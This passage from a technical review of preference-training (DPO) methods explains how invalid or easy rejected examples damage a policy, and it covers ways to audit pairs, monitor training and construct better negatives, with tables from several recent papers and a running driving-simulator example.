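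These easy negatives can crowd out the useful one because the loss averages the margins over all negatives. Suppose there are 15 negatives and $\beta = 1$, as in Hu and colleagues' main experiments. Training has moved the positive ahead of 14 easy negatives by a margin of 6 each, but its margin over the one difficult negative is 0, so the policy still confuses that item with the right answer. The average margin is 5.6, so the loss is already below 0.004 and the weight on the whole example is about 0.0037. The difficult negative receives one fifteenth of that weight. If it were the only negative in an ordinary DPO pair, its weight would be 0.5, roughly 2,000 times as large.

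As with the trajectory that has one mistake in 20 steps, the loss combines one important term with many unimportant ones, and training can lower it through the unimportant ones.

The proposed method, DynamicPO, selects the negatives that the model currently rates above the positive. If there are none, it groups the negatives by probability and keeps the most probable group. It also adjusts $\beta$ for each negative. The table shows how often the trained model picked the right item from a list of 21, with DMPO and DynamicPO both starting from 15 negatives.

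| Dataset | DMPO | DynamicPO | DynamicPO without the selection of negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM (music) | 58.5% | 66.6% | 58.8% |
| Goodreads (books) | 53.5% | 67.3% | 53.7% |
| Steam (video games) | 63.8% | 69.9% | 63.8% |

Nearly all the improvement disappears without the selection step, so choosing negatives matters far more than adjusting $\beta$. A simpler rule that always keeps the three most probable negatives achieved most of the improvement, reaching 64.9% on LastFM and 66.5% on Goodreads.

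Part of the harm comes from the averaging in DMPO. Hu and colleagues added their method to two other losses that use several negatives, MPPO and S-DPO. Both already scored higher than DMPO on all three datasets, and the method added 2 to 5 percentage points to MPPO but less than 1 point to S-DPO. S-DPO combines its negatives with a softmax, which automatically gives the most difficult ones more weight. The harm therefore comes from letting easy negatives count as much as difficult ones, rather than from having many easy negatives.

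The two recommendation studies are in tension. Hu and colleagues got better results by concentrating on the negatives the model finds most probable, while Huang and colleagues got better results by not always choosing the hardest ones. The number of items searched may explain the difference. The most probable of 15 sampled items is usually still a worse recommendation than the right one, but the most probable item in a catalogue of thousands may well be something the user would have enjoyed.

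The way researchers score recommenders makes this hard to settle. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, the only correct answer is the item the user chose next. If training suppresses another item the user would have liked just as much, the score doesn't fall, and it may even rise because the chosen item has one fewer competitor. A driving test that accepted only the recorded driver's route would have the same fault, because a policy that had lost the other safe way around an obstacle would score higher than one that still used both.

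## Checking the pairs before training and the policy during it

A developer can find most invalid negatives before training starts. The checks range from a text comparison to hundreds of simulator runs per pair. A dataset that passes every check can still damage a policy, for example if it omits the policy's most likely mistake, so the developer also has to monitor the policy during training.

### Checks on the pairs

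Both responses in a pair must belong to the same state, as DPO's derivation assumes. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, recommends storing the prompt once, in its own field beside the two responses. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts model training, warns that mismatched formatting between the two responses corrupts the preference signal. Comparing the prompts takes almost no compute. For a policy that outputs actions, the comparison should also cover anything relevant that the prompt leaves out, such as tyre wear. This check mainly catches pairs in which someone has filled in a missing negative with a response from another state, such as a steering angle from a different bend.

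The most important check is whether the rejected response is really worse than the chosen one, because it identifies equal negatives. This is easy to check when the task has a right answer. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) used a small model's attempts at 5,000 reasoning problems as candidate rejected responses and kept only the 2,475 with a wrong final answer, so about half of the candidates would have been bad negatives.

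Driving has no answer key, but the engineer can restore the state in her simulator, force each of the two actions, let a competent program finish the lap, and compare how often each succeeds. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, she needs about 17 runs of each action if the preferred one succeeds 90% of the time and the rejected one 50%. If the rejected one succeeds 80% of the time, she needs about 200 of each. If the program that finishes the lap can't complete a right-hand pass, starting one will look like a mistake even when it is a good action.

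When nothing can be rerun, a person or another model has to judge whether a rejected action was really wrong. A model judge can itself put valid actions among the negatives by marking them as invalid. *Q-Reflector* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge whether an agent's last action on a phone was a valid step in its task. On 1,082 steps that people had verified, GPT-5.2 recognised 95% of the invalid steps but accepted only 51% of the valid ones. If a developer had used its verdicts to choose rejected actions from that set, about 298 of the 744 chosen, or 40%, would have been valid. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a model built for operating screens, missed 42% of the invalid steps, but only about 15% of the steps it flagged were valid. It would be the better judge for this purpose, because missing an invalid step loses the developer one possible pair, while flagging a valid step trains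 the policy away from a good action.

Public datasets can also contain mislabeled pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared the labels in open DPO datasets with scores from an independent reward model. In most task categories, a "non-negligible portion" of the labels did not match the reward model's scores. The reward model may be wrong, so a mismatch is a reason to review a pair, not proof that its label is false. Some developers also require a minimum gap between the scores of the two responses in a pair. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which trains models to transcribe documents, requires a gap of at least 200 points when either response scores 900 or more, to exclude ambiguous choices between two good transcriptions.

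Two responses can also differ in wording but make the same decision. A program can find these near-duplicates by stripping the formatting, extracting the decision from each response and comparing the decisions. The decision might be a final answer, a tool call with its arguments, or a steering angle rounded to some tolerance. Once someone has written the program, the check takes little compute, so it makes sense to run it before any rollouts. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* reports that removing repeated questions and pairs with identical final answers from a public set of 3,000 reasoning pairs left 1,659.

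*TOUMAII* (2026), a dataset for training models to call software tools, kept 46.8% of about 9.6 million candidate pairs. In most of the discarded pairs, the rejected call was no different from the correct one under the scoring rules. In the next largest group, the preferred call contained long free text, which a program can't reliably check for equivalence. Another rule removed rejected responses that matched a later preferred turn, because the same call becomes correct within a few turns.

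The tolerance for steering angles should depend on outcomes, because rounding too coarsely would delete rejected actions that are close to the preferred one but worse.

To find implausible negatives, the developer samples several responses from the current policy in the same state and checks whether the rejected response has a similar probability per token. This takes a few samples and one pass of the model over each response. A fixed cut-off on total probability doesn't work, because all long responses are improbable. A sequence of 20 actions that the policy takes with probability 0.5 each has a probability of about one in a million, yet it may be typical. The per-token average can obscure one absurd token, so the developer also checks the token where the chosen and rejected responses first differ.

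*P²-DPO* applied a filter of this kind to 5,733 pairs. It removed pairs with a margin outside the central 95% and pairs in which either response had a very high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text's tokens are on average. It set the thresholds to keep about 95% of the data. Thresholds set this way remove outliers, but they would also keep about 95% of a dataset in which most negatives were implausible.

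The same pass over the responses produces the hidden embeddings for the CHES score, which flags pairs that the model represents similarly, such as two differently worded refusals. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of their refusal pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores, DPO made the models refuse more often instead of less. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. The main drawback of filtering is therefore that it discards data, including some pairs that may have valid negatives.

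### An audit of 100 pairs

Rollouts or human review are often too expensive for a whole dataset, so the engineer starts with a sample. Suppose she draws 100 of her 8,000 pairs at random. Her reviewers see the two responses in each pair in random order, without the labels, and may answer that neither is better. They find that the rejected response is as good as the preferred one in 18 pairs.

The best estimate for the whole dataset is 18%, or 1,440 pairs. The 95% interval, by Wilson's method for proportions, is about 12% to 27%, or roughly 940 to 2,130 pairs. If she reviewed 400 pairs and found the same rate, the interval would narrow to about 15% to 22%. At three minutes a pair, reviewing 100 pairs takes five hours, reviewing 400 takes 20 hours, and reviewing all 8,000 would take 400 hours.

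She may not need the extra precision. Even at the low end, over 900 pairs train the policy to avoid a good action, and a tighter interval wouldn't help her find them. She can learn more from the 18 pairs she already has. If they are scattered around the track and chance decided which response was preferred, their effects may largely cancel. But if 17 of them come from forks, and in each the driver's left-hand pass is preferred to an equally good right-hand one, the policy will probably stop taking the right-hand route.

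In that case she can write a rule that removes every pair comparing two clean passes at a fork but keeps pairs that reject a crash there. If the sample is representative, the rule removes about 1,360 pairs and leaves 6,640. Only one of the other 83 pairs in her sample was invalid, but the interval for that rate extends to 6.5%, so as many as 430 invalid pairs could remain. She should check the rule on a new random sample, because she designed it to fit the first one.

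If the 18 pairs have nothing in common, she can review the whole dataset, look for better negatives, or keep the doubtful pairs and change how they are used in training. *PLC-DPO* (2026) takes the last approach. For each pair, it estimates the probabilities that the label is right, that it is reversed, and that the responses are tied. The paper uses its estimate of reversed labels as a soft diagnostic, not a measure of how accurately the method corrects them, because real datasets contain errors that nobody has marked.

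The number of equal negatives that will damage a policy depends on the task and on how those negatives cluster, so no single percentage will be safe in every case. The direct test is to train one policy on all the pairs and another on the cleaned set, then compare them on the task.

### When no valid pair exists

Some developers drop an input if they can't find a valid negative for it. *Q-Reflector* trains a model to judge an agent's actions on a phone, using 880 transitions whose correct verdicts people had audited. For each transition, Guo and colleagues sampled five responses from the model being trained. Complete, correctly formatted responses could serve as preferred if their verdict was right and as rejected if it was wrong. After removing duplicates, they kept at most two rejected responses per transition and paired each with a correct response to the same transition. They excluded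 any transition that didn't have at least one eligible response of each kind.

This gave 559 pairs. Each contributing transition supplied one or two, so at least 321 of the 880 transitions supplied none. Leaving out a transition probably loses little if the model answered correctly all five times, since there was no mistake to correct. But the transitions it got wrong all five times are also left out of DPO training, and those are among the ones it most needs to learn.

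The rejected responses are plausible because they come from the model being trained. But only the verdict determines which response is preferred, and a response can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. The loss covers the whole response, so training then reinforces the faulty reason too.

Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, used stricter rules for a different task. Their models read two accounts of the same event and list the statements the accounts agree on, those they conflict on, and those found in only one. The preferred response was the correct list, and the rejected one came from a weaker model. The rejected response had to omit correct items, add wrong ones, or replace correct items with wrong ones. For omissions and additions, it could be longer or shorter than the correct list by at most a quarter, or by one item if that was larger, so that the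 policy couldn't learn to judge a list by its length. When the weaker model supplied nothing suitable, Hossain and Karmaker altered the correct list using statements from the same two accounts. If that also failed, they removed the example.

These negatives are wrong by construction, but DPO still performed poorly on the hardest part of the task, listing the conflicts. Three of the four models scored lower after DPO than with prompting alone. The largest, Qwen-3-8B, fell from 22.7 to 18.6 on a scale of 0 to 100, while SFT raised it to 50.8. Hossain and Karmaker suggest that the two lists may differ in only a few items, which gives DPO a weak signal. The rules also didn't check whether the policy in training would make the same mistakes as the weaker model, so some negatives may have been implausible.

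### Logging both probabilities

The preferred and rejected responses need separate log-probability curves. Fireworks AI tells its users that "increasing margins indicate the policy is learning preferences", but the margin can also grow while both responses lose probability. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) measures, at each checkpoint, how far each response's log-probability has moved since training began.

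The DPO trainer from Hugging Face already records both log-probability changes, multiplied by $\beta$, as "rewards/chosen" and "rewards/rejected". This scaling can make a large drop look small. With $\beta = 0.1$, a chosen reward of −0.5 means the average log-probability has fallen by 5, which for a typical pair makes the preferred response about 150 times less likely.

Some decline is normal if the model went through SFT on the same preferred responses. Suppose SFT worked perfectly, so that the reference policy matches the distribution of preferred responses. The average change is then

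$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = -\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big) \le 0,$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative. Any movement away from the reference policy therefore lowers the average. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews work that concludes from this that DPO inevitably makes preferred responses less likely. That is too strong, because the match is never exact and preferred responses do gain probability in some experiments. But the formula explains why a slow decline is weak evidence of harm on its own.

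The engineer should also track the probability of good responses that aren't in any pair, such as a right-hand pass or a recovery from late braking, because it can fall while both standard curves look normal.

### Running the task

Log-probabilities on fixed responses don't show what the policy now does. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), which trains agents to follow rules, a DPO run that "stops writing" had a lower loss after four steps (0.44) than a control run (0.65). Writing presumably means changing a record in the benchmark, such as cancelling an order. An agent that never changes a record breaks few rules, but it can't do much of its job.

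A single success rate can hide large changes. *Q-Reflector*'s model judged 78.4% of test steps correctly before its last two stages of training, GRPO and then DPO, and 82.2% afterwards. Over those two stages, the share of valid steps that it accepted rose from 69.2% to 86.8%, but the share of invalid steps that it caught fell from 90.4% to 76.1%. With DPO before GRPO, overall accuracy was similar, at 80.4%, but the model accepted only 75.0% of valid steps and caught 87.4% of invalid ones. It was therefore more likely to misjudge a valid step than an invalid one, while the reverse was true of the model trained with GRPO first.

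The developer should run the first test before training, with the same prompt used in training. The conversational audio study shows why. Its models receive requests such as "make it warmer" and must answer with two coordinates that set an equaliser. The training signal came from about 90,000 listener judgements, so the rejected settings were the ones listeners liked less. The table shows how often models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters formatted their answers to unfamiliar requests correctly.

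| $\beta$ | DPO, 0.5B | DPO, 1.5B | GRPO, 0.5B | GRPO, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 10% | 94% | 100% |

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* attributes the gap partly to DPO not supervising answers outside each pair, whereas GRPO gives the lowest reward to every malformed answer it samples. The paper also says that preferred answers likely became less probable at low $\beta$, but it reports no measurement of this.

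Some DPO runs may have failed to learn the format rather than forgotten it. The DPO gradient is proportional to $\beta$, so with $\beta = 0$ the loss printed in the paper shouldn't change the policy at all, and the 0% in that row probably describes the models before training. The paper reports format rates of 54% for the smaller untrained model and 100% for the larger, but with a much more detailed prompt than the trained models received. The drop from 69% to 10% is also consistent with a failure to learn the format. The paper suggests that a large $\beta$ can hold the model too close to its starting point, which would harm the format only if the starting model was poor at it.

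A later experiment in the paper is more informative because it reports the format rate before DPO began. The researchers applied DPO with $\beta = 1$ to ten policies already trained with GRPO. The format rate fell in three cases, once from 100% to 74%, rose in two and stayed the same in five. In one of the unchanged cases, every answer was still well formed, but the average quality score, where 1 is the setting listeners liked best, fell from 0.50 to 0.27, which a format check alone would not have detected.

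### Counting the ways to succeed

A success rate can also stay level while the policy loses one of its routes. The engineer can detect this by running many attempts from the same fork and sorting the successful ones by route. She should sample actions from the policy's probabilities, because always taking the most probable action will show only one route even if the policy has learned two.

The number of attempts matters. If the policy goes right 5% of the time, 20 attempts will contain no right-hand pass about 36% of the time, and 60 attempts about 5% of the time. Counting the routes that appear at least once is also too forgiving, so she can compute an effective number of modes,

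$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k \log q_k\Big),$$

where $q_k$ is the share of successes that use route $k$. Two equally common routes give 2. In the earlier fork example, with right as an equal negative, a margin gain of 4 lowers the figure to 1.09, although the policy still goes right now and then. A more direct test is to block the left-hand route and see whether the policy still gets through.

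### Patterns and when to stop

The causes in this table follow from how the losses work. No experiment has measured how often each one is responsible, so they are places to look first.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Loss stays near 0.693 and the margin hardly moves | Near-duplicate negatives, contradictory labels or a very low learning rate | Compare decisions after normalising the format |
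| Rejected response was very improbable from the start, and the margin grows mostly because it falls further | Implausible negatives | Compare it with samples from the policy |
| Both responses lose probability and task success holds | Harmless displacement, or the normal decline after SFT | Read the responses that gained |
| Both responses lose probability and task success falls | Harmful displacement | Look at pairs with high CHES scores |
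| Success holds but the effective number of modes falls | Equal negatives, or imitation of one route only | Find the pairs that reject the lost route |
| More outputs are invalid, but the valid ones are as good as before | Probability is moving to malformed outputs that appear in no pair | Sample the invalid outputs |
| Normal starts go well, but the policy can't recover from a disturbance | Whole trajectories rejected for one mistake | Find where each rejected trajectory went wrong |

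Stopping a run is easier if the limits are already in place. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends setting them before the run and acting as soon as one is crossed. It reports that most failed runs show signs of trouble 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly drops. Two of those signs are a steady fall in the entropy of the policy's choices, from about 0.4 per token towards 0.05, and, for agents that use tools, a rising share of outputs that a program can't parse. Both are worth logging in a DPO run, but the warning time may differ.

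The engineer could test the policy on 200 attempts before training and again every 50 steps. If it starts with a 90% success rate, chance alone gives the difference between two tests a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A reasonable rule would be to stop if any of these happens in two consecutive tests:

- success is more than 6 points below its starting level;
- the share of invalid outputs is more than 6 points above its starting level;
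- a route that made up at least a fifth of the successes at the start has lost more than half of its share.

She then goes back to the last checkpoint that passed every test. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, as Hossain and Karmaker did for all their methods, is riskier with DPO because that loss can keep improving while the policy gets worse. If invalid pairs caused the damage, restarting from the restored checkpoint with a lower learning rate would only delay the same damage, so she should correct the pairs first.

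## Finding or making valid negatives

An audit may leave a developer with too few pairs, and the engineer with two hundred clean laps started with no rejected actions. She can look for them in five main places.

| Source of the rejected response | Main cost | Condition most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| A failed attempt by the policy | Running the task and scoring the result | The attempt is worse as a whole, but many of its actions may be good |
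| The policy's own action in a recorded state | A few samples, with no run of the task | It may be as good as the preferred action |
| Another model's output | Calls to that model and a check that the output is wrong | The policy might never produce it, or it may differ mainly in style |
| An edited copy of a good response | Almost nothing for a random edit, a model call for a deliberate mistake | The policy might never produce it, or the edit may not change the decision |
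| A random or empty response | Nothing | The policy would almost never produce it |

Collecting failed attempts takes more simulator runs as the policy improves. The engineer needs about ten runs for each failure if the policy crashes on one attempt in ten, and about a hundred if it crashes on one in a hundred.

Random and empty responses are trivial to generate, but most are implausible negatives, so the policy learns little more from them than it would from a demonstration. An empty response can even be correct. On a straight stretch of road, the best steering input is often none, and a pair that rejects it would train the policy to steer unnecessarily.

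### Learning from failed attempts

Exploration-Based Trajectory Optimization (ETO) is a common way to use a policy's own failures as negatives. The policy first imitates expert trajectories and then attempts tasks itself. ETO uses a reward score to identify the failed attempts, then pairs each one, as the rejected example, with the expert's trajectory as the preferred example.

Later papers that used ETO as a baseline got mixed results. In *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), ETO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on three agent benchmarks from 60.9 after SFT to 63.5. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) tested ETO on τ-bench retail, where an agent uses tools to help simulated shop customers. It improved on SFT by 10 to 12 percentage points in the two smaller models. In the 9-billion-parameter model it scored 20.9% against 21.7% for SFT, with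 a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three runs, which is too much variation to show whether ETO helped.

In *Co-Evolving Agents*, Jung, Padhi and colleagues (2025) argue that a policy's raw failures are often too poor to be informative. If the rejected trajectory is far from a solution, DPO mostly raises the probability of the expert trajectories, and the policy overfits to a small set of them. They train a second policy, the failure agent, to produce higher-scoring failures. Each of its DPO pairs contains two failed attempts at the same task, with the higher-scoring one preferred. They treat a failure that scores 0.8 out of 1 as a harder negative than one that scores 0.5.

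The main policy then trains on three kinds of pair: the expert's trajectory against the policy's own attempt, the expert's trajectory against the failure agent's, and one failure against another. Jung and colleagues add a small imitation term but switch it off when both trajectories are failures, since the policy would otherwise learn to copy a failed attempt. They report large improvements over competing methods in online shopping, simulated science experiments and database queries.

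All three of those environments give partial credit. If a simulator records only "finished" or "crashed", the engineer needs another score, such as the distance covered before the crash, to rank failures. Near-successes also give DPO more good behavior to push down. A lap with eleven good corners and one bad one is a harder negative than a lap that ends at the first bend, but it contains far more good driving.

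### One wrong action at each expert state

*Agentic-DPO* avoids whole failed attempts. It makes a negative for a single decision, using the states that the expert trajectories already contain. The method calls the policy in training the student, and works as follows:

1. Train the student by SFT on the expert trajectories, and freeze a copy as the reference policy.
2. Take a state from an expert trajectory and sample four candidate actions from the current student. The environment doesn't run any of them.
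3. Discard candidates that a program can't parse and candidates that make the same decision as the expert, such as a call to the same tool with its arguments in a different order.
4. Use the most probable remaining candidate as the rejected action and the expert's action as the preferred one.
5. If no candidate remains, skip that state for this round.

After a batch of training steps, the procedure draws new candidates from the updated student. The main experiments used five such rounds.

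The skip rule concentrates the pairs on states where the student still differs from the expert. If the student matches the expert's action 90% of the time, the method skips the state in about 66% of draws because all four candidates match. If the student matches only half the time, the method skips the state in about 6% of draws.

Chen and Yuille also vary the format of tool calls. The same call can appear in several notations or with renamed tools, but both actions in a pair always share the same format, so the student can't lower the loss by preferring one notation to another. Some training examples include an earlier wrong action and its correction in the history, which gives the student some practice at continuing after a mistake.

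These negatives meet two of the conditions for validity almost automatically, because the student has just produced the action and the filter removes actions that differ only in form. But the procedure doesn't check that the rejected action is worse.

### How much of the gain comes from the negatives

The next table shows the 9-billion-parameter model's success rates on τ-bench retail and the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on StableToolBench, a test of tool use.

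| Training | τ-bench retail, 9B | StableToolBench, 2B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 21.7% | 57.1% |
| SFT with varied formats | 23.8% | 83.4% |
| DFT, a modified SFT loss | 33.0% | 85.2% |
| ETO | 20.9% | 85.3% |
| GRPO | 40.0% | 85.0% |
| Agentic-DPO | 41.4% | 90.9% |

On τ-bench, Agentic-DPO's 1.4-point lead over GRPO is smaller than the variation between runs, so the two methods performed about equally well. But each Agentic-DPO training step took only 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, compared with 13.6 times for GRPO, which needs fresh conversations with the simulated customer.

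Only part of the gain over SFT comes from the negatives. On StableToolBench, varying the formats accounts for 26 of the 34 points gained and requires no rejected actions. On τ-bench, the formats add only 2 points, but DFT, which also uses no rejected actions, achieves more than half of the improvement.

The ablations raise a more serious doubt. Chen and Yuille removed one component at a time and tested each version on StableToolBench with two models.

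| Version | Qwen3.5-2B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT with varied formats, before any preference training | 83.4% | 72.4% |
| Preference training without the imitation term | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Preference training without the initial SFT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Full method | 90.9% | 76.5% |

Preference training without the imitation term left both models about 10 points below SFT with varied formats, which is the full method without its preference rounds. The rejected actions came from the student and differed in substance from the expert's, but training on the contrast alone still damaged the policy. Chen and Yuille say that the imitation term keeps the expert action from losing probability, which suggests that likelihood displacement caused the damage. Good actions among the negatives could also have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate the two possible causes.

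The imitation term is also very strong. Its coefficient is 0.5, while $\beta$ is 0.008 and shrinks further with the square root of the action's length. For an action of 16 tokens, the comparison initially raises the expert action's log-probability with a coefficient of 0.001, so by the printed formulas imitation pushes 500 times as hard. (When the comparison is the only term, a small $\beta$ gives less protection, because common optimisers rescale small gradients.)

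As the algorithm is written, both terms use the states that the skip rule did not remove. Part of the improvement may therefore come from extra imitation at the states where the student errs. Training on those states with the imitation term alone would test this, but the paper reports no such run.

No ablation tests the rule for choosing the negative, either. The closest evidence is that accuracy improved when the number of candidates rose from one to between two and four, then levelled off. This could mean that the most probable mistake makes a better negative, since a single candidate leaves no choice. However, adding candidates also raises the chance of finding any action that differs from the expert's. For a student that matches the expert 90% of the time, that chance rises from 10% with one candidate to 34% with four. A fair test would keep four candidates and pick randomly among those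 that differ from the expert's action, instead of picking the most probable one.

### Why the first step resembles imitation

Chen and Yuille prove that when negatives are sampled from the reference policy without filtering, the first DPO step points in the same direction as an SFT step. The argument is short for a policy with an independent logit for each action.

Let $q$ be the distribution of the expert's actions in some state. At the start of training every pair has a weight of one half, and raises the preferred action's logit as much as it lowers the rejected one's. Averaged over many pairs, the upward push is distributed as $q$ and the downward push as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the gradient with respect to the logits $z$ is

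$$\nabla_z \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \frac{\beta}{2}\,(\pi_{\text{ref}} - q), \qquad \nabla_z \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \pi_{\text{ref}} - q.$$

The two gradients differ only by the factor $\beta/2$.

If the expert always goes left at the fork, DPO's first step therefore changes the logits in the same proportions as imitation does, and the logit for right, the other good route, falls the most. Sampling negatives from the policy adds no information about which actions are bad, because the preference pairs only show that the expert went left.

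DPO can continue to resemble SFT after the first step. Pan and colleagues analyse a simplified online version of DPO, with fixed preferred responses and newly generated rejected ones, and find that it essentially reduces to SFT on the preferred responses. By their formula, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is exactly the distribution of preferred responses if the rejected responses come from the reference policy and $\beta = 1$. SFT aims for the same distribution.

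With a smaller $\beta$, the optimal policy exaggerates the expert's habits. Suppose two routes are equally good, and the expert goes left 60% of the time and right 40%. The reference policy goes each way half the time. At $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy copies the expert's 60 to 40 split. At $\beta = 0.1$ the formula raises each ratio to the tenth power, so the optimal policy goes left 98% of the time.

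### When the different action is just as good

Filtering the candidates and using the most probable survivor as the negative changes the calculation at the fork. Suppose again that the expert goes left. The original policy goes left 45% of the time and right 45% of the time, so at least one of four candidates goes right about 91% of the time. The filter removes every candidate that goes left. Going right is more probable than crashing or stopping, so a candidate that goes right becomes the negative whenever there is one. About 95% of the resulting pairs therefore reject the right-hand route, and about 5% reject a crash or a stop.

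With unfiltered negatives, the first step pushed "right" down nine times as hard as the crash. With the filtered pairs, it pushed "right" down about 36 times as hard as the crash. If the two routes are equally good, a rule designed to find the student's most likely mistake will instead find its best alternative.

Chen and Yuille extend their proof to filtered negatives, but only for an expert who takes a single action in each state. They show that a small enough step that includes the imitation term moves the policy closer to that action. They note that the proof would need further conditions if the expert had several possible actions. Moving closer to the recorded action also improves the policy only if the alternatives are worse.

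How often this matters depends on the task. When a customer gives a name and a postcode, usually only one set of arguments will find the account, so a different call is almost always a mistake. Agentic-DPO's results on τ-bench, which scores whether the agent completes the customer's task, suggest that equally good alternatives were not common enough there to cancel the benefits. Mind2Web, a benchmark of recorded web browsing, provides weaker evidence on this point because a policy gets no credit for a good action that isn't in the recording.

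Driving has many equally good actions, so a rejected action may be as good as the chosen one. The engineer can easily catch some of these cases by searching her other laps for the rejected action. Suppose a pair prefers passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right. If the driver passed the same obstacle on the right in any clean lap, the engineer should drop the pair. If no lap contains a right-hand pass, she has learned only that this driver prefers the left, and she needs a simulator run to test whether passing on the right is worse.

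### Whole trajectories, segments or single steps

A developer using simulator runs also has to decide how much of an attempt each pair should compare. Whole attempts at a bend are easy to label, because one car got round and the other didn't, but comparing them penalises the sound actions in the failed attempt along with the mistake. Comparing single actions isolates the mistake, but somebody has to judge whether the action was wrong. Segments of a few actions are a compromise between the two, and they suit manoeuvres that make sense only as a unit, such as braking, turning in and accelerating out.

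Gao and colleagues combine all three in hierarchical preference learning (HPL). A frozen policy, trained by SFT, generates the rejected side of every pair:

- **Trajectory:** it attempts the whole task, and the attempt becomes a negative if it scores below the expert's.
- **Step:** it takes over at some point in the expert's trajectory and continues to the end. The pair compares everything the expert did from there with everything the policy did.
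- **Segment:** it takes over at the start of an expert segment and produces the same number of actions.

HPL scores a segment by having the frozen policy finish the task five times from where the segment ends and averaging the results. It uses the scores to filter the segment pairs and to order them for training, from short pairs with a large score gap to long pairs with a small one.

Agentic-DPO has no such check on its negatives, but a check based on five runs is weak. If the expert's segment and the alternative each lead to success 70% of the time, the expert's will still score higher in about 36% of comparisons by chance. The check works better when the success rates really differ. If they are 90% and 50%, five runs rank the two segments correctly about 88% of the time and reverse them about 3% of the time.

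The scores below are averages over three benchmarks: household tasks in a text-based simulator, online shopping and database queries. IPR is an earlier method that uses only step-level pairs. The HPL rows differ in how the expert's trajectory is divided into segments.

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.0 | 60.9 |
| ETO (whole trajectories) | 55.4 | 63.5 |
| IPR (steps) | 55.5 | 63.8 |
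| HPL, three equal segments | 58.5 | 65.2 |
| HPL, three actions per segment | 56.7 | 66.3 |
| HPL, divided where the policy is uncertain | 57.0 | 66.9 |
| HPL, divided by GPT-4o into sub-tasks | 59.4 | 67.3 |

Whole trajectories and single steps perform almost equally well on their own, and every version of HPL has a higher average than either. With GPT-4o's sub-tasks, the 7B model gained most on household tasks in familiar settings, where it reached 82.6% against 73.1% for IPR. Dividing the trajectory by meaning worked best for both models. The other versions ranked differently for each model, with three equal segments coming second for the small model and last for the large one.

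The training order explains part of HPL's lead. When Gao and colleagues trained the 7B model on all the segment pairs at once, its average fell from 67.8 to 65.3 (in a separate set of runs), which leaves an advantage of about 1.5 points over IPR. Extra supervision may account for some of that advantage, because HPL uses more kinds of data than either single-level method and more simulator runs to score them. Even so, removing the segment loss hurt performance more than removing either of the other losses, which is direct evidence that segments contribute.

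The paper also argues theoretically that segment pairs can greatly reduce the variance of the loss while adding little bias. The segment length this requires depends on a discount factor, the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps for each step of delay. With a discount of 0.99, a maximum reward of 1, $\beta = 0.1$ and an allowed bias of 0.1, the formula gives a segment of about 530 actions. The tasks in the experiments give a single reward at the end, which corresponds to a discount close to 1, so the argument gives little support for segments of three actions, and the evidence for short segments is the measured scores.

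The engineer could sensibly use a segment that runs from just before the braking point to the exit of the bend. She can run the simulator from the end of each segment, and rejecting a segment lowers the probability of far fewer good actions than rejecting the whole lap.

### Does the rejected response matter much?

Finding or making valid negatives is worth the effort only if better negatives produce a better policy, and research findings conflict on whether they do. In the original CPO paper, Xu and colleagues compared two kinds of rejected translation while keeping the preferred translations the same. The natural negatives were the lowest-scoring of three fluent translations, one by GPT-4, one by the model about to be trained and one by a person. To make the artificial negatives, they deleted each word of the preferred translation with probability 0.15 and swapped neighbouring words with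 probability 0.3.

The scores come from KIWI-XXL, an automatic judge of translation quality.

| Training | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.50 | 82.66 |
| SFT on the preferred translations | 81.99 | 82.42 |
| DPO, natural negatives | 81.36 | 82.07 |
| CPO, garbled negatives | 82.18 | 83.13 |
| CPO, natural negatives | 82.43 | 85.74 |

Garbled negatives left the model close to where SFT alone would have, as expected if an implausible negative works like a demonstration. The model didn't end up worse than it started, so this experiment shows that garbled negatives waste the contrast, not that they damage the model. Natural negatives helped much more, especially in translation out of English.

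KIWI-XXL was also used to help choose the natural negatives, which may have favoured them in this comparison. Xu and colleagues found similar gains on a metric not used in the selection, and four bilingual judges preferred the CPO model to the starting one. Those checks support CPO with natural negatives in general, but the human judges didn't rate the model trained on garbled ones.

Singh, Su and Howard (2026), in *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A*, generated plausible but wrong solutions to use as negatives. Their models answer questions that require combining several tables. GPT-4o wrote step-by-step solutions, and the researchers kept those with the right final answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote each one to be fluent but wrong. One question asks for the total price of products that meet two conditions. The rejected solution checks only one condition and includes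 a product that should have been left out.

The 1,920 resulting pairs gave these average accuracies over four test sets. DPO and CPO started from the same SFT checkpoint.

| Model | SFT on correct solutions | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 30.5% | 16.8% | 41.3% |
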